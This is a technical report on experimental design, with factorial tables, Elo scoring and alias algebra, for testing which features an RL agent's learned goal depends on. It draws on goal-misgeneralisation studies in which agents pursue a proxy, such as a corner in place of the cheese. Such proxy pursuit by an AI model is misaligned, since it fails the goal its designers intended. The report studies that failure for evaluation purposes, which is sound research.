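| A star on its own | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Any group of fewer than three | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Any group of stars | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A test with only one-star and three-star scenes gives the same result for an agent that wants a lone star and an agent that accepts any group of fewer than three. Adding a two-star scene distinguishes them. Including a scene with an empty alcove also shows how often the agent enters for reasons unrelated to stars.

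Changing the number of objects also changes what the agent can choose from. In the keys and chests gridworld, the agent can open at most three chests whether a maze has 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, so both kinds of maze offer the same number of rewards. A fully crossed design also needs mazes with 3 of each and 10 of each. In a maze with 10 of each, the agent can open ten chests, so that cell differs from the others in the available reward as well as in the two counts. The experimenter must either end every episode after three chests are opened or compare the agent with the best possible result for each cell.

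### Impossible and invisible cells

Some combinations of levels cannot exist. A scene with no objects has no object colour, so a count of zero cannot be crossed with colour and has to be a separate control. Three stars may not fit into a corner that holds one, and walls may make some positions unreachable. Listing the combinations before testing reveals these cases while the levels are still easy to change.

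Objects the agent can't see are easier to overlook, because a person usually looks at a sharper picture than the agent does. Langosco and colleagues' maze game shrank each image from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this completely erased the red line in about half of them, but the yellow gem in only about 20%. An agent can't reject a line that is missing from its input, so they call the evidence that it preferred the gem "relatively weak".

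To check whether the agent can see the object, the experimenter can generate the agent's input for each test scene with and without it. If the two inputs are identical, the object is invisible to the agent. If they differ in only a few pixels, the object may be too faint to be useful. The check depends only on the scene, so the experimenter can safely use it to decide which episodes to drop. Dropping episodes because the agent behaved strangely in them would remove some of the evidence the test is meant to collect.

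Sometimes the background hides a whole cell, as a black floor hides the black star in the channel table. That leaves three cells for estimating four quantities: the average, the effects of the red and blue channels, and their interaction. A different background can restore the missing cell, but it can also create other problems. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on grey backgrounds, where lines of every colour they used were visible in all three channels, the asymmetry between red and green lines disappeared, but the agents lost much more of their ability in the tests. In Brown and Young's mazes, which had black walls, agents trained on black objects relied on shape instead of colour. A background that resembles one level of a feature can therefore affect what the agent learns in training as well as what it can see in the test.

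### Four measures

An experimenter can record the approach rate, which object the agent reaches first, how many steps it takes, and how often it reaches neither of two objects.

| Measure | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approach rate | shows how strongly the agent responds to one object | accidental contact raises it |
| First object reached | ranks two objects that the agent would approach if each were alone | cannot show whether the agent wants either |
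| Steps taken | reveals hesitation and loss of skill | depends on distance and skill as well as on the goal |
| Neither object reached | reveals indifference or confusion | depends on the time limit |

The same behaviour can show a stronger or weaker preference depending on the measure. Suppose an agent reaches a red disc first in 60 of 100 episodes, a blue star first in 20, and neither in 20. It chose the disc in 60% of all episodes, but in 75% of those in which it reached either object. Both figures are correct, so an experimenter who picks one after seeing the data can make the preference look weaker or stronger. Experimenters should therefore settle in writing, before testing starts, the measure, the time limit, the treatment of episodes with no contact and the rule for excluding scenes.

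### The baseline for accidental contact

An agent heading for one object may cross another on the way. To find out how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. They therefore treat reaching an object first 80% of the time, not 100%, as a full preference for it.

A simple correction follows if we assume that the agent always heads for one of the two objects and crosses the other first with probability q. If it heads for object A in a share t of episodes, the share s in which it reaches A first is

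s = t(1 − q) + (1 − t)q, so t = (s − q) / (1 − 2q)

With q = 0.2, an observed share of 65% means the agent headed for A in 75% of episodes, and 80% means it always did. A share of 90% gives t = 1.17, which is impossible, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. The agent may be steering around the other object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on a red line, then had them choose between a red line and a blue or green one. They saw shares above 80% and suggest that the agents may have treated the other line as a wall.

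The 20% figure applies to small mazes without dead ends, and an experimenter who uses another environment should measure the baseline there. The baseline may also differ between the cells of one test, since an object in a corridor is harder to avoid than one in a corner. The right comparison is therefore an invisible object in each position and for each count. A cell that was useless for testing colour because the object was invisible can provide this baseline.

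### Competence in every cell

A low approach rate can mean that the agent doesn't prefer the object or that it can no longer navigate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore recorded the average episode length alongside each preference. Trained agents needed about 4 steps to reach a goal and random agents about 96, so an agent that took 60 steps had lost most of its skill. The loss was sometimes tied to a particular level, so a single competence check on the training scene would have missed it. In the test on black backgrounds, for example, agents that preferred the red line to the green line lost some skill, whereas those that preferred the green line did not.

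The average can mislead too. An agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of mazes and gets stuck in the rest until a 500-step limit has a mean of about 200 steps and a median of 4. It looks worse than random by the mean and perfect by the median. Reporting both, or the share of episodes that run out of time, avoids the problem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that such cases were rare in their data.

In a scene with one object, the number of steps to that object is a poor measure of competence, because an agent that competently heads elsewhere will also take a long time to reach it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore scored each agent on the proxy as well as the true goal. An agent that missed the cheese but reached the corner could still navigate. For keys and chests, where the proxy is harder to define, they recorded the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. The separating mazes had only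 three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggested that the mouse valued keys too highly. In the running example, the experimenter could record whether an agent that ignores the blue star goes straight to the right-hand wall or wanders. If it wanders, adding a red star to the same scene shows whether it can still navigate there.

### Turning pairwise choices into scores

Two-object tests produce a long list of percentages, one for each pair. The Bradley–Terry model condenses them into one number per object. It assumes, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, that each item has a hidden strength p, and that choices are a noisy reflection of these strengths. The probability of choosing object i over object j is

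P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If a red disc has a strength of 3 and a blue star a strength of 1, the agent chooses the disc in 3/4 of the episodes in which it reaches either. Multiplying all the strengths by the same factor changes nothing, so only their ratios matter. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences between scores. The Elo system, best known from chess, uses the same model with a different scale:

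P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A difference of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a difference of about 191 points (400 × log₁₀ 3) corresponds to odds of 3 to 1.

Suppose the agent also chooses a red star over a red disc in 80% of the episodes in which it reaches either. Those are odds of 4 to 1, or 241 points. The model now predicts that the odds of choosing the red star over the blue star, a pair not yet tested, are 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, so the agent should choose the red star 92% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

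Choices between objects leave the zero of this scale undetermined, just as they left the constant c in the earlier formula for an object's value. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes it by requiring the scores to add up to zero. That is enough for ranking objects. Brown and Young, who scored the objects in their mazes in this way, instead included "neither object reached" as an extra competitor and set its score to zero. They turned each three-way result into three comparisons by leaving out one outcome at a time. For the agent that reached the disc in 60 episodes, the star in 20 and neither in 20, the comparisons are:

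| Comparison | Episodes | Odds | Difference in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red disc against blue star | 60 to 20 | 3 to 1 | 191 |
| Red disc against neither | 60 to 20 | 3 to 1 | 191 |
| Blue star against neither | 20 to 20 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

With "neither" fixed at zero, the blue star scores 0, the red disc 191, and the red star 432, which is 241 points above the disc. These scores can replace the values in the earlier formula, with the fixed zero as c.

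This zero depends on the time limit. If a longer limit changes the counts to 72, 24 and 4, the disc's score rises to 502 and the star's to 311. The gap between them is still 191, but both objects look much more attractive. A positive score is not evidence of pursuit either. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, even an agent moving at random usually reached an object before time ran out, so both objects would have scored above zero. The experimenter should compare the scores with those of a random agent under the same time limit.

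*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that real preferences often violate the model's assumptions, which include transitive preferences and a single score for each item. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one agent that seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, which no set of scores can reproduce. However, they attributed the cycle to chance because the agent's preferences were so close to even. Before interpreting the scores, an experimenter should check them on pairs left out of the fit, as Brown and Young did. The experimenter should also choose the scale in advance, because an interaction between two features can appear in percentages but disappear in Elo points.

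## Testing every combination

A *full factorial* design tests every cell, so the experimenter doesn't have to assume anything about which features matter or how they combine. Three two-level features give only eight cells.

### Eight cells for colour, shape and position

In this constructed test, count stays at one object per scene, and the agent pursues only red stars. It approaches the object in 90% of episodes when colour and shape are both as in training, and in 10% otherwise, whichever wall the object is at. The experimenter, who doesn't know this, tests all eight cells:

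| Cell | Scene | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Approach rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +++ | red star, right | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 90 |
| ++− | red star, left | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 90 |
| +−+ | red disc, right | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 10 |
| +−− | red disc, left | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 10 |
| −++ | blue star, right | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 10 |
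| −+− | blue star, left | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 10 |
| −−+ | blue disc, right | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 10 |
| −−− | blue disc, left | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 10 |

The columns for A (colour), B (shape) and C (position) repeat the levels. Each interaction column is the product of its factors' columns. For example, AB is + where colour and shape have the same sign and − where they differ.

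One rule, which Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, set out for any number of two-level features, gives all seven effects. Multiply each result by its sign in the effect's column, add the products, and divide by half the number of cells, which is 4 here:

colour: (90 + 90 + 10 + 10 − 10 − 10 − 10 − 10) / 4 = 40

shape: (90 + 90 − 10 − 10 + 10 + 10 − 10 − 10) / 4 = 40

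colour × shape: (90 + 90 − 10 − 10 − 10 − 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 40

position: (90 − 90 + 10 − 10 + 10 − 10 + 10 − 10) / 4 = 0

The other three effects, AC, BC and ABC, are also 0, so position makes no difference for any combination of colour and shape. The experimenter can therefore average the two walls, which gives the four-cell table from the start of this report. The three nonzero effects are each 0.4 when written as shares instead of percentages.

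The two main effects would be misleading without the interaction. Predictions from the main effects alone start at the overall mean of 30% and add or subtract 20 percentage points for each feature. This gives 70% for the red star, 30% for the red disc and the blue star, and −10% for the blue disc, which is impossible. Including the interaction, which adds 20 points where the AB sign is + and subtracts 20 where it is −, gives the observed rates of 90%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

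If the agent pursued red stars only at the right-hand wall, the first cell would be 90 and the other seven 10. All seven effects would then be 20 points, including the three-way interaction. A goal that requires more features together produces more effects, and each one is smaller.

### Why every episode informs every effect

Every effect column has four plus signs and four minus signs, so each effect compares one half of the episodes with the other half. With 100 episodes per cell, for example, the colour × shape interaction compares two groups of 400 episodes: those in which both features have their trained value or both have changed, and those in which only one has changed. The experimenter estimates all seven effects by regrouping the same 800 episodes.

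No effect distorts the estimate of another, because any two columns have the same sign in four rows and opposite signs in the other four. For example, two of the four cells with a red object contain stars and two contain discs, and the same is true of the four with a blue object. An agent that pursued stars of any colour would therefore have the same average rate for red objects as for blue ones, and its colour effect would be zero.

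Box and Hunter give the variance of each estimated effect as 4σ²/N, where N is the number of observations and σ² is the variance of a single observation. If an episode succeeds with probability p, its outcome has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is either 90% or 10%. With 800 episodes, the variance of each effect is 4 × 0.09 / 800 = 0.00045, and the standard error is the square root of that, about 2.1 percentage points. An experimenter who changed one feature at a time would need 400 episodes in each of four cells, or 1,600 in total, to estimate three effects this precisely, and could not estimate any interactions.

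The formula assumes that all observations are uncorrelated and equally variable. Approach rates often break the second assumption because an episode's variance depends on the rate in its cell. The variance is 0.25 at a rate of 50%, nearly three times the 0.09 at 10% or 90%. If every cell were at 50%, the standard error would be 3.5 points instead of 2.1. When rates are unequal, the safe method is to calculate p(1 − p)/n for each cell, where p is its approach rate and n is its number of episodes, then add the eight values, divide by 16 and take the square root.

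These standard errors describe one agent. More episodes make them smaller, but don't show whether another agent with the same training would behave the same way. Fisher made the same distinction in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), recalling that experimenters at Rothamsted had somewhat confused the aims of greater precision and a valid estimate of error. For a claim about a training method, a valid estimate of error has to come from the differences between separately trained agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents trained identically except for the random seed could prefer different objects, so these differences can be large.

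With several agents, the experimenter should calculate the effects for each one before averaging. Suppose five of ten agents pursue anything red and the other five pursue any star:

| Agents | Red star | Red disc | Blue star | Blue disc | Colour effect | Shape effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five that pursue red objects | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Five that pursue stars | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
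| Average of all ten | 90 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The bottom row looks like an agent that gives equal weight to colour and shape, and none of the ten agents is like that.

### How the number of cells grows

Each additional two-level feature doubles the number of cells. It also doubles the number of quantities to estimate, because k features have one average and 2ᵏ − 1 effects:

| Two-level features | Cells | Main effects | Two-way interactions | Higher interactions |
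|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 7 | 128 | 7 | 21 | 99 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 45 | 968 |

Box and Hunter remark that with many features, having so many estimates becomes "almost an embarrassment". Testing them all also risks false discoveries. If seven features had no effect at all and the experimenter tested each of the 127 effects at the usual 5% level, about six would appear significant. Box and Hunter expect interactions among three or more variables to be negligible in many practical situations, where the response changes smoothly or the versions of a variable have something in common. That expectation is reasonable for a chemical process but less safe for an agent that may have learned to pursue one exact combination of features.

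More cells don't necessarily require more episodes. An experimenter can spread 800 episodes over 8 cells or 16 and still estimate the colour effect by comparing 400 episodes with 400 others. But with 16 cells, the result for each cell is less precise, so it's harder to notice a cell in which the agent can't see the object or has lost its skill.

Additional levels require more data. With four colours, the same 800 episodes give 200 per colour, so a comparison between two particular colours uses only half of the data. The number of cells is the product of the numbers of levels, and a feature with s levels needs s − 1 numbers to describe its main effect. Crossing four colours with six shapes gives 24 cells, which can be described by one average, three numbers for colour, five for shape, and 3 × 5 = 15 for their interaction. If the objects are tested in pairs, 24 objects give 24 × 23 / 2 = 276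 possible pairs. If each object could also be at either of two positions, there would be 48 versions and 1,128 pairs.

*Design of Experiments with Multiple Independent Variables* (Collins, Dziak and Li, 2009) treats the choice between a complete and a reduced design as a matter of managing resources. For a small simulated agent, test episodes are usually plentiful. Seven features at 100 episodes per cell take 12,800 episodes, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran more than 10 million. Training was a greater burden for them, since each agent took about 40 hours on a graphics processor in the original maze game and about 40 minutes in their simplified version. In such a setting, the experimenter will often do better to run every cell and save effort elsewhere.

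### The largest published example

Brown and Young appear to have run the largest published test that fully crosses the features of a goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more agents but tested only selected pairs of objects. Brown and Young crossed colour and shape twice, first in the training goals and then in the test objects.

The 12 training goals were a cross, a diamond, a plus sign and a ring, each in black, red and blue. They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps in 8×8 mazes, with the agent and the goal in random squares so that position was never confounded with colour or shape. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 on each step that didn't reach it. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the four shapes in red and in black. They left out blue because red and blue each occupy one colour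 channel, so they expected symmetrical results. This gave 12 + 96 = 108 agents. Another 190 agents had a distractor in at least some of their training, for a total of 298.

The test added one colour, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, that had never been goals. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 test episodes per pair, or 27,600 in total, and all the agents together ran about 8.2 million.

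Before interpreting any preferences, Brown and Young checked that each agent's choices were consistent enough to summarize with one Elo score per object. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the remaining quarter, repeating this until every pair had been held out once. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, on average, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This average includes agents trained with distractors but excludes near-ties, in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. Including near-ties would lower it somewhat.

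To find out how much an agent valued a feature, they averaged the agent's scores over all the objects with that feature. The score for "cross", for example, is the average over crosses of all four colours. A main effect is the difference between two such averages, so it can't show whether the agent values a red cross more than its colour and shape would separately suggest.

Shape influenced these choices more than colour overall, but not for every shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Testing only the cross would have exaggerated the importance of shape, and testing only the diamond would have reversed the conclusion. Each of these two results comes from a single agent, and the averages also come from small samples. For agents trained once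 without a distractor, each shape's average comes from three agents and each colour's from four.

The two-stage agents kept some preferences from their first goal after training on the second. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited how much it learned to value the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

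A colour absent from the latest training stage may still attract the agent. Suppose the agent in the running example had learned to reach blue discs before it learned to reach the red star. If blue were used as the changed colour, the agent might approach the blue star because of its earlier training, and the colour effect would look small even if red mattered a great deal. Choosing levels that were never part of a training goal avoids this problem.

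### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on, without looking at its network. The model replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, as many as there are features. An object's value v is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the value of "neither object" is fixed at zero. With one object in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching it is

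P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The model simulates training by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers to make the agent more likely to reach the goal. The objective also includes a term that discourages certainty, so the adjustment stops once the goal's value reaches a fixed target. A table of weights, the saliency matrix, determines how fast each feature gains value and how much of that gain carries over to other features. The model has 57 settings: the matrix's 55 entries, the starting value, and the strength of the term that discourages certainty. Brown and Young fitted these settings once for all 298 agents.

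The fitted matrix gives each feature a learning strength. The cross has the highest, 8.9, followed by the ring and the plus sign at 6.1, blue at 4.8, red at 4.5, the diamond at 3.5 and black at 1.6. The diamond is weaker than red and blue, which fits the behaviour of the agent trained on the red diamond. From the same matrix, one can calculate how much of a trained goal's value passes to objects that share only one of its features. If all values start at zero, the shares are:

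| Training goal | Same shape, blue | Same colour, other shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | blue cross, 63% | red diamond, 29% |
| Red diamond | blue diamond, 42% | red cross, 42% |

The bottom row also helps explain why a second stage can have so little effect on a new feature. After training on the red diamond, the red cross already has 42% of its target value, so the second stage only has to add the other 58%, which it splits between red and the cross. When two goals share no features, the second stage has to add much more value, but it barely changes the value of the first goal's features.

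The model predicted held-out agents almost as well as the agents it was fitted to. Including training order helped only a little, since a version that treated both stages as simultaneous did nearly as well on the full data. Brown and Young conclude that order has real effects but explains only a small part of the variation.

### How much interaction is there?

The model assumes that colour and shape contribute separately to an object's value, so a red cross is worth the value of red plus the value of the cross. This sets the interaction weight g to zero in the earlier formula. Brown and Young acknowledge that the assumption may fail when goals have a more complex structure. Their results allow a rough test of it in their own mazes.

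They measured each model's error by comparing the observed shares of the three outcomes (first object, second object, neither) with the predicted ones. For each pair of objects, the loss is the sum over the outcomes of

observed share × ln(observed share / predicted share)

and is zero for a perfect prediction. If an agent reaches one object in 60% of episodes, the other in 20% and neither in 20%, a prediction of one third for each outcome has a loss of 0.15. If one outcome always happens, the same prediction has a loss of 1.10. Averaged over all agents and pairs, the losses were:

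| Prediction | Fitted numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One third for each outcome | 0 | 0.3679 |
| From training history, no carry-over between features ("Diagonal S") | 12 | 0.1765 |
| The same, plus terms for pairs of features ("Quadratic") | 67 | 0.1605 |
| From training history, with carry-over (the proposed model) | 57 | 0.1513 |
| One value per feature, fitted to each agent's choices | 2,980 | 0.1247 |
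| One value per object, fitted to each agent's choices | 7,152 | 0.0921 |

Comparing the bottom two rows gives the most direct measure of the interaction. With one value per object, a red cross can have any value, but with one value per feature, it must be worth red plus cross. Going from random prediction to one value per object lowers the loss by 0.3679 − 0.0921 = 0.2758. Going to one value per feature lowers it by 0.3679 − 0.1247 = 0.2432, which is 88% as much. One could conclude that colour and shape hardly interact, and that the interaction accounts for the remaining 12%.

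Brown and Young calculated both losses in-sample, on the same choices to which they had fitted the values. A fit with more numbers always does at least as well in such a comparison, even if the extra numbers only capture noise, but noise probably explains little of the difference here. One of the ten feature values is redundant, because adding the same amount to every colour and subtracting it from every shape changes nothing. The 24 object values therefore have 15 more degrees of freedom than the nine remaining feature values, exactly the number needed for the interaction. If there were no interaction and the episodes were independent, the 15 extra numbers would lower the average loss by about 15 / (2 × 100 × 276), or 0.0003, whereas the actual difference is 0.0326.

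A bigger problem is that the 88% depends heavily on what it is compared with. Consider a constructed agent that pursues exactly one of the 24 objects, reaching it in 90% of episodes when it is alone in the maze, and reaches each of the others in 10%. Its goal is entirely conjunctive. These are the losses when the prediction is whether it reaches a single object:

| Prediction for the constructed agent | Loss | Share of possible reduction |
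|---|---|---|
| 50% for every object | 0.368 | 0% |
| 13% for every object, its average rate | 0.068 | 82% |
| Best fit with one value per feature | 0.034 | 91% |
| One value per object | 0 | 100% |

A fit with one value per feature achieves 91% of the possible reduction, even though this agent pursues only one exact combination of colour and shape. Most of this reduction comes from predicting that the agent usually reaches nothing, which requires no information about features. The fit also gets the most important prediction badly wrong, estimating that the agent reaches its one goal in 48% of episodes instead of 90%. This error has little effect on the average because the goal is only one of 24 objects.

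The constructed agent sees one object at a time, while Brown and Young's agents saw two, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But Brown and Young report that their agents typically didn't pursue most objects either. The 88% is therefore compatible with both weak interactions and a strong preference for the exact object an agent trained on. A better baseline than random prediction would be a model that ignores colour and shape but accounts for how often each agent reaches no object.

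The Quadratic model adds terms for pairs of features, so each combination of colour and shape can have a value beyond the sum of its parts. To limit the number of settings, Brown and Young also removed the carry-over between features from this model. Its higher loss than the proposed model therefore does not by itself show that interactions are unimportant. The fair comparison is with Diagonal S, which also lacks this carry-over but has no pair terms.

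In that comparison, Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories at a time. Adding the pair terms lowered the loss from 0.1786 to 0.1637, a difference of about four times either model's standard error. The Quadratic model was also better at predicting agents with two training stages from agents with one, and agents trained with distractors from agents trained without. These tests use agents left out of the fit, so the improvement isn't just due to having more parameters.

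The Quadratic model's advantage is less clear for the choice between two objects. When Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, Diagonal S did slightly better on their main measure, with a loss of 0.0823 against 0.0856, although they describe the ranking of the models as consistent across all their measures. The Quadratic model still predicted the preferred object more often, in 77.3% of pairs against 75.3%. The pair terms may therefore help more in predicting whether an agent pursues anything than in predicting which object it prefers.

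Some of the remaining error is unrelated to colour and shape. Even if one value per object were exactly right, random variation over 100 episodes per pair should leave an average loss of about 0.01, but the observed loss was 0.0921. An object's attraction must depend partly on what else is in the maze, unless the fitting procedure stopped short of the best values. The agent could produce this pattern by accidentally touching one object on its way to another.

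Brown and Young argue that their many symmetrical combinations of training goals partly make up for having only one random seed per agent. This is reasonable for averages over many agents, but the symmetry can't show whether a preference found in one agent would reappear if that agent were retrained with a different seed.

A more direct test would measure how much each agent values the object it was trained to pursue. For each of the 12 agents trained on a single goal without a distractor, a researcher could fit one value per feature using only the pairs that don't include the goal, then add the values of the goal's colour and shape. If the agent's choices imply a clearly higher value for the goal than this sum, the agent values the combination for more than its separate features. Brown and Young have published their data, so this test would not require training new agents.

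## Testing a fraction of the combinations

A *fractional factorial* design tests a chosen subset of the combinations. For example, seven two-level features have 128 combinations, but eight well-chosen ones are enough to estimate all seven main effects if the features don't interact. When an agent has a conjunctive goal, the features do interact, and a fractional design can show a large effect for a feature that the agent ignores.

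The method comes from agriculture, where every extra combination takes up land. Finney (1943), in *The fractional replication of factorial arrangements*, extended Fisher's work at Rothamsted to experiments that leave out some of the combinations. (Later articles date the paper to 1945.) A 1946 article, *Recent developments in the design of field experiments*, explains that every effect in such an experiment has at least one alias, so the experiment can't show which of them caused an observed difference. In 1961 Box and Hunter introduced the idea of resolution, which grades fractions by which effects they mix together. No published test of a reinforcement-learning agent's goal appears to have used a fraction, so all the examples with agents are constructed.

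### Half of the eight cells

An experimenter can halve the eight cells of colour, shape and position by starting with the four combinations of colour (A) and shape (B). Multiplying the signs of A and B gives the column for their interaction, AB, and the experimenter uses this column to set position (C). A rule such as C = AB is called a *generator*. This one puts the object at the right-hand wall when colour and shape are both as in training or both changed, and at the left-hand wall when only one has changed.

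Suppose the agent pursues only red stars and ignores position, as in the full test of all eight cells:

| Cell | Scene | A | B | C = AB | Approach rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +++ | red star, right | + | + | + | 90 |
| +−− | red disc, left | + | − | − | 10 |
| −+− | blue star, left | − | + | − | 10 |
| −−+ | blue disc, right | − | − | + | 10 |

Each effect is again the sum of the signed rates divided by half the number of cells, which is now 2:

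colour: (90 + 10 − 10 − 10) / 2 = 40

shape: (90 − 10 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 40

position: (90 − 10 − 10 + 10) / 2 = 40

Position appears to matter as much as colour and shape, although its true effect is zero. The earlier formula for the approach rate, with its average m, seven effects and signs a, b and c, shows where the 40 points come from. In the four tested cells, c always equals ab. Since any sign multiplied by itself is +1, it follows that ac = b, bc = a and abc = 1, and the formula shrinks to

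rate = (m + ½ABC) + ½[(A + BC)·a + (B + AC)·b + (C + AB)·c]

The calculation for position therefore estimates C + AB, the sum of the position effect and the colour × shape interaction, which here is 0 + 40 = 40.

Increasing the episodes per cell from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error of each estimate from 3 percentage points to 0.3, but the estimate for position stays near 40, so the experimenter only becomes more certain of a false result. Running the other half of the cells, with C = −AB, also gives a false result. The estimate is then C − AB, which is −40, and the agent would seem to avoid the right-hand wall.

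Several different goals produce these same four rates. An agent may require any two of the three features, or all three:

| What the agent pursues | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | A + BC | B + AC | C + AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red stars | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Red objects at the right-hand wall | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
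| Stars at the right-hand wall | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Red stars at the right-hand wall | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

At least one interaction must be present in this example. If the three features had separate effects of 40 points and no interactions, the approach rate for a blue disc at the left-hand wall, which was not tested, would be 30 − 20 − 20 − 20 = −30%, which is impossible. This check can't identify which interactions are present, and it works only because the effects are so large. If the rates were 60, 40, 40 and 40, the same calculation would give 30%, which is a possible rate.

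The error is just as easy to make with ordinary measurements. NIST's *Process Improvement*, part of an engineering statistics handbook from the US standards institute, gives eight example measurements for three factors and estimates the main effects from four of them. Repeating the calculation for all eight measurements and for the other four gives:

| Factor | All eight cells | Four cells with X3 = −X1X2 | Four cells with X3 = X1X2 |
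|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 8.5 | 8 | 9 |
| X2 | 1.5 | 16 | −13 |
| X3 | 6.5 | 10 | 3 |

The two halves give similar estimates for the effect of X1 but not for X2, although NIST describes the estimates from the two halves as similar but slightly different. X2 looks like the most important factor in both halves, but with opposite signs, and it has hardly any effect in the full data. This happens because X1 and X3 have a large interaction (−14.5), which is subtracted from the effect of X2 in one half and added to it in the other.

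### From a generator to an alias table

Larger fractions need more than one generator, and there are too many aliases to find by inspecting columns. A short algebra finds them all. It treats each letter as a column of signs and writes I for a column of plus signs. Any column multiplied by itself is I, so a letter that occurs twice in a product drops out. The steps are:

1. Write down every combination of some of the features, enough to fill the cells available.
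2. Give each remaining feature a generator, which sets its column equal to a product of the existing ones.
3. Multiply both sides of each generator by the new feature. C = AB becomes CC = ABC, or I = ABC. The product on the right is a *word*.
4. Multiply the words by one another in every possible way. The complete list, set equal to I, is the *defining relation*.
5. Multiply an effect by every word in the defining relation to find its aliases.

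The defining relation for the four-cell example is I = ABC. Multiplying it by A gives A = AABC = BC, multiplying by B gives B = AC, and by C gives C = AB, as derived above. ABC equals I, so it is aliased with the average. Each generator halves the number of cells, so a design with k features and p generators has 2ᵏ⁻ᵖ cells, and its defining relation has 2ᵖ − 1 words.

A minus sign in a generator selects a different fraction with the same aliases, apart from their signs. A good reason to use only plus signs when testing an agent is that the test then always includes the all-plus cell, in which every feature is as in training.

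### Resolution

The *resolution* of a fraction is the length of the shortest word in its defining relation, usually written as a Roman numeral. A three-letter word splits into one letter and two, so some main effects are aliased with two-way interactions. A four-letter word splits into one and three or into two and two, so some main effects are aliased with three-way interactions, and some two-way interactions are aliased with each other.

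| Resolution | Main effects are aliased with | Two-way interactions are aliased with |
|---|---|---|
| III | two-way interactions | main effects, and often each other |
| IV | three-way interactions | each other |
| V | four-way interactions | three-way interactions |

In each row, some of these effects may also have longer aliases or no alias as short as the one given.

A design of resolution II aliases main effects with each other. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives a chemical example with four runs, in which a temperature of 250° always goes with 1.0% catalyst and 200° with 1.5%. No analysis of those runs can separate the effect of temperature from that of catalyst. The conflict test between a red disc and a blue star has the same flaw, with the defining relation I = −AB. So does training with the blue disc as a distractor, for which I = AB = AC = BC.

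### Four features in eight cells

Adding count (D) to the test doubles the full design to 16 cells. With three objects in some scenes, the response has to be the share of episodes in which the agent enters the alcove that holds them, as in the earlier test of number. The generator D = ABC cuts the design back to eight cells, with the defining relation I = ABCD and resolution IV. The agent that pursues only red stars, in any number and at either wall, gives these rates:

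| Cell | Scene | AB | CD | Approach rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++++ | one red star, right | + | + | 90 |
| ++−− | three red stars, left | + | + | 90 |
| +−+− | three red discs, right | − | − | 10 |
| +−−+ | one red disc, left | − | − | 10 |
| −++− | three blue stars, right | − | − | 10 |
| −+−+ | one blue star, left | − | − | 10 |
| −−++ | one blue disc, right | + | + | 10 |
| −−−− | three blue discs, left | + | + | 10 |

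The columns for AB and CD are identical. The full alias table, with the estimates for this agent, is:

| Effect | Alias | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A, colour | BCD | 40 |
| B, shape | ACD | 40 |
| C, position | ABD | 0 |
| D, count | ABC | 0 |
| AB, colour × shape | CD, position × count | 40 |
| AC, colour × position | BD, shape × count | 0 |
| AD, colour × count | BC, shape × position | 0 |

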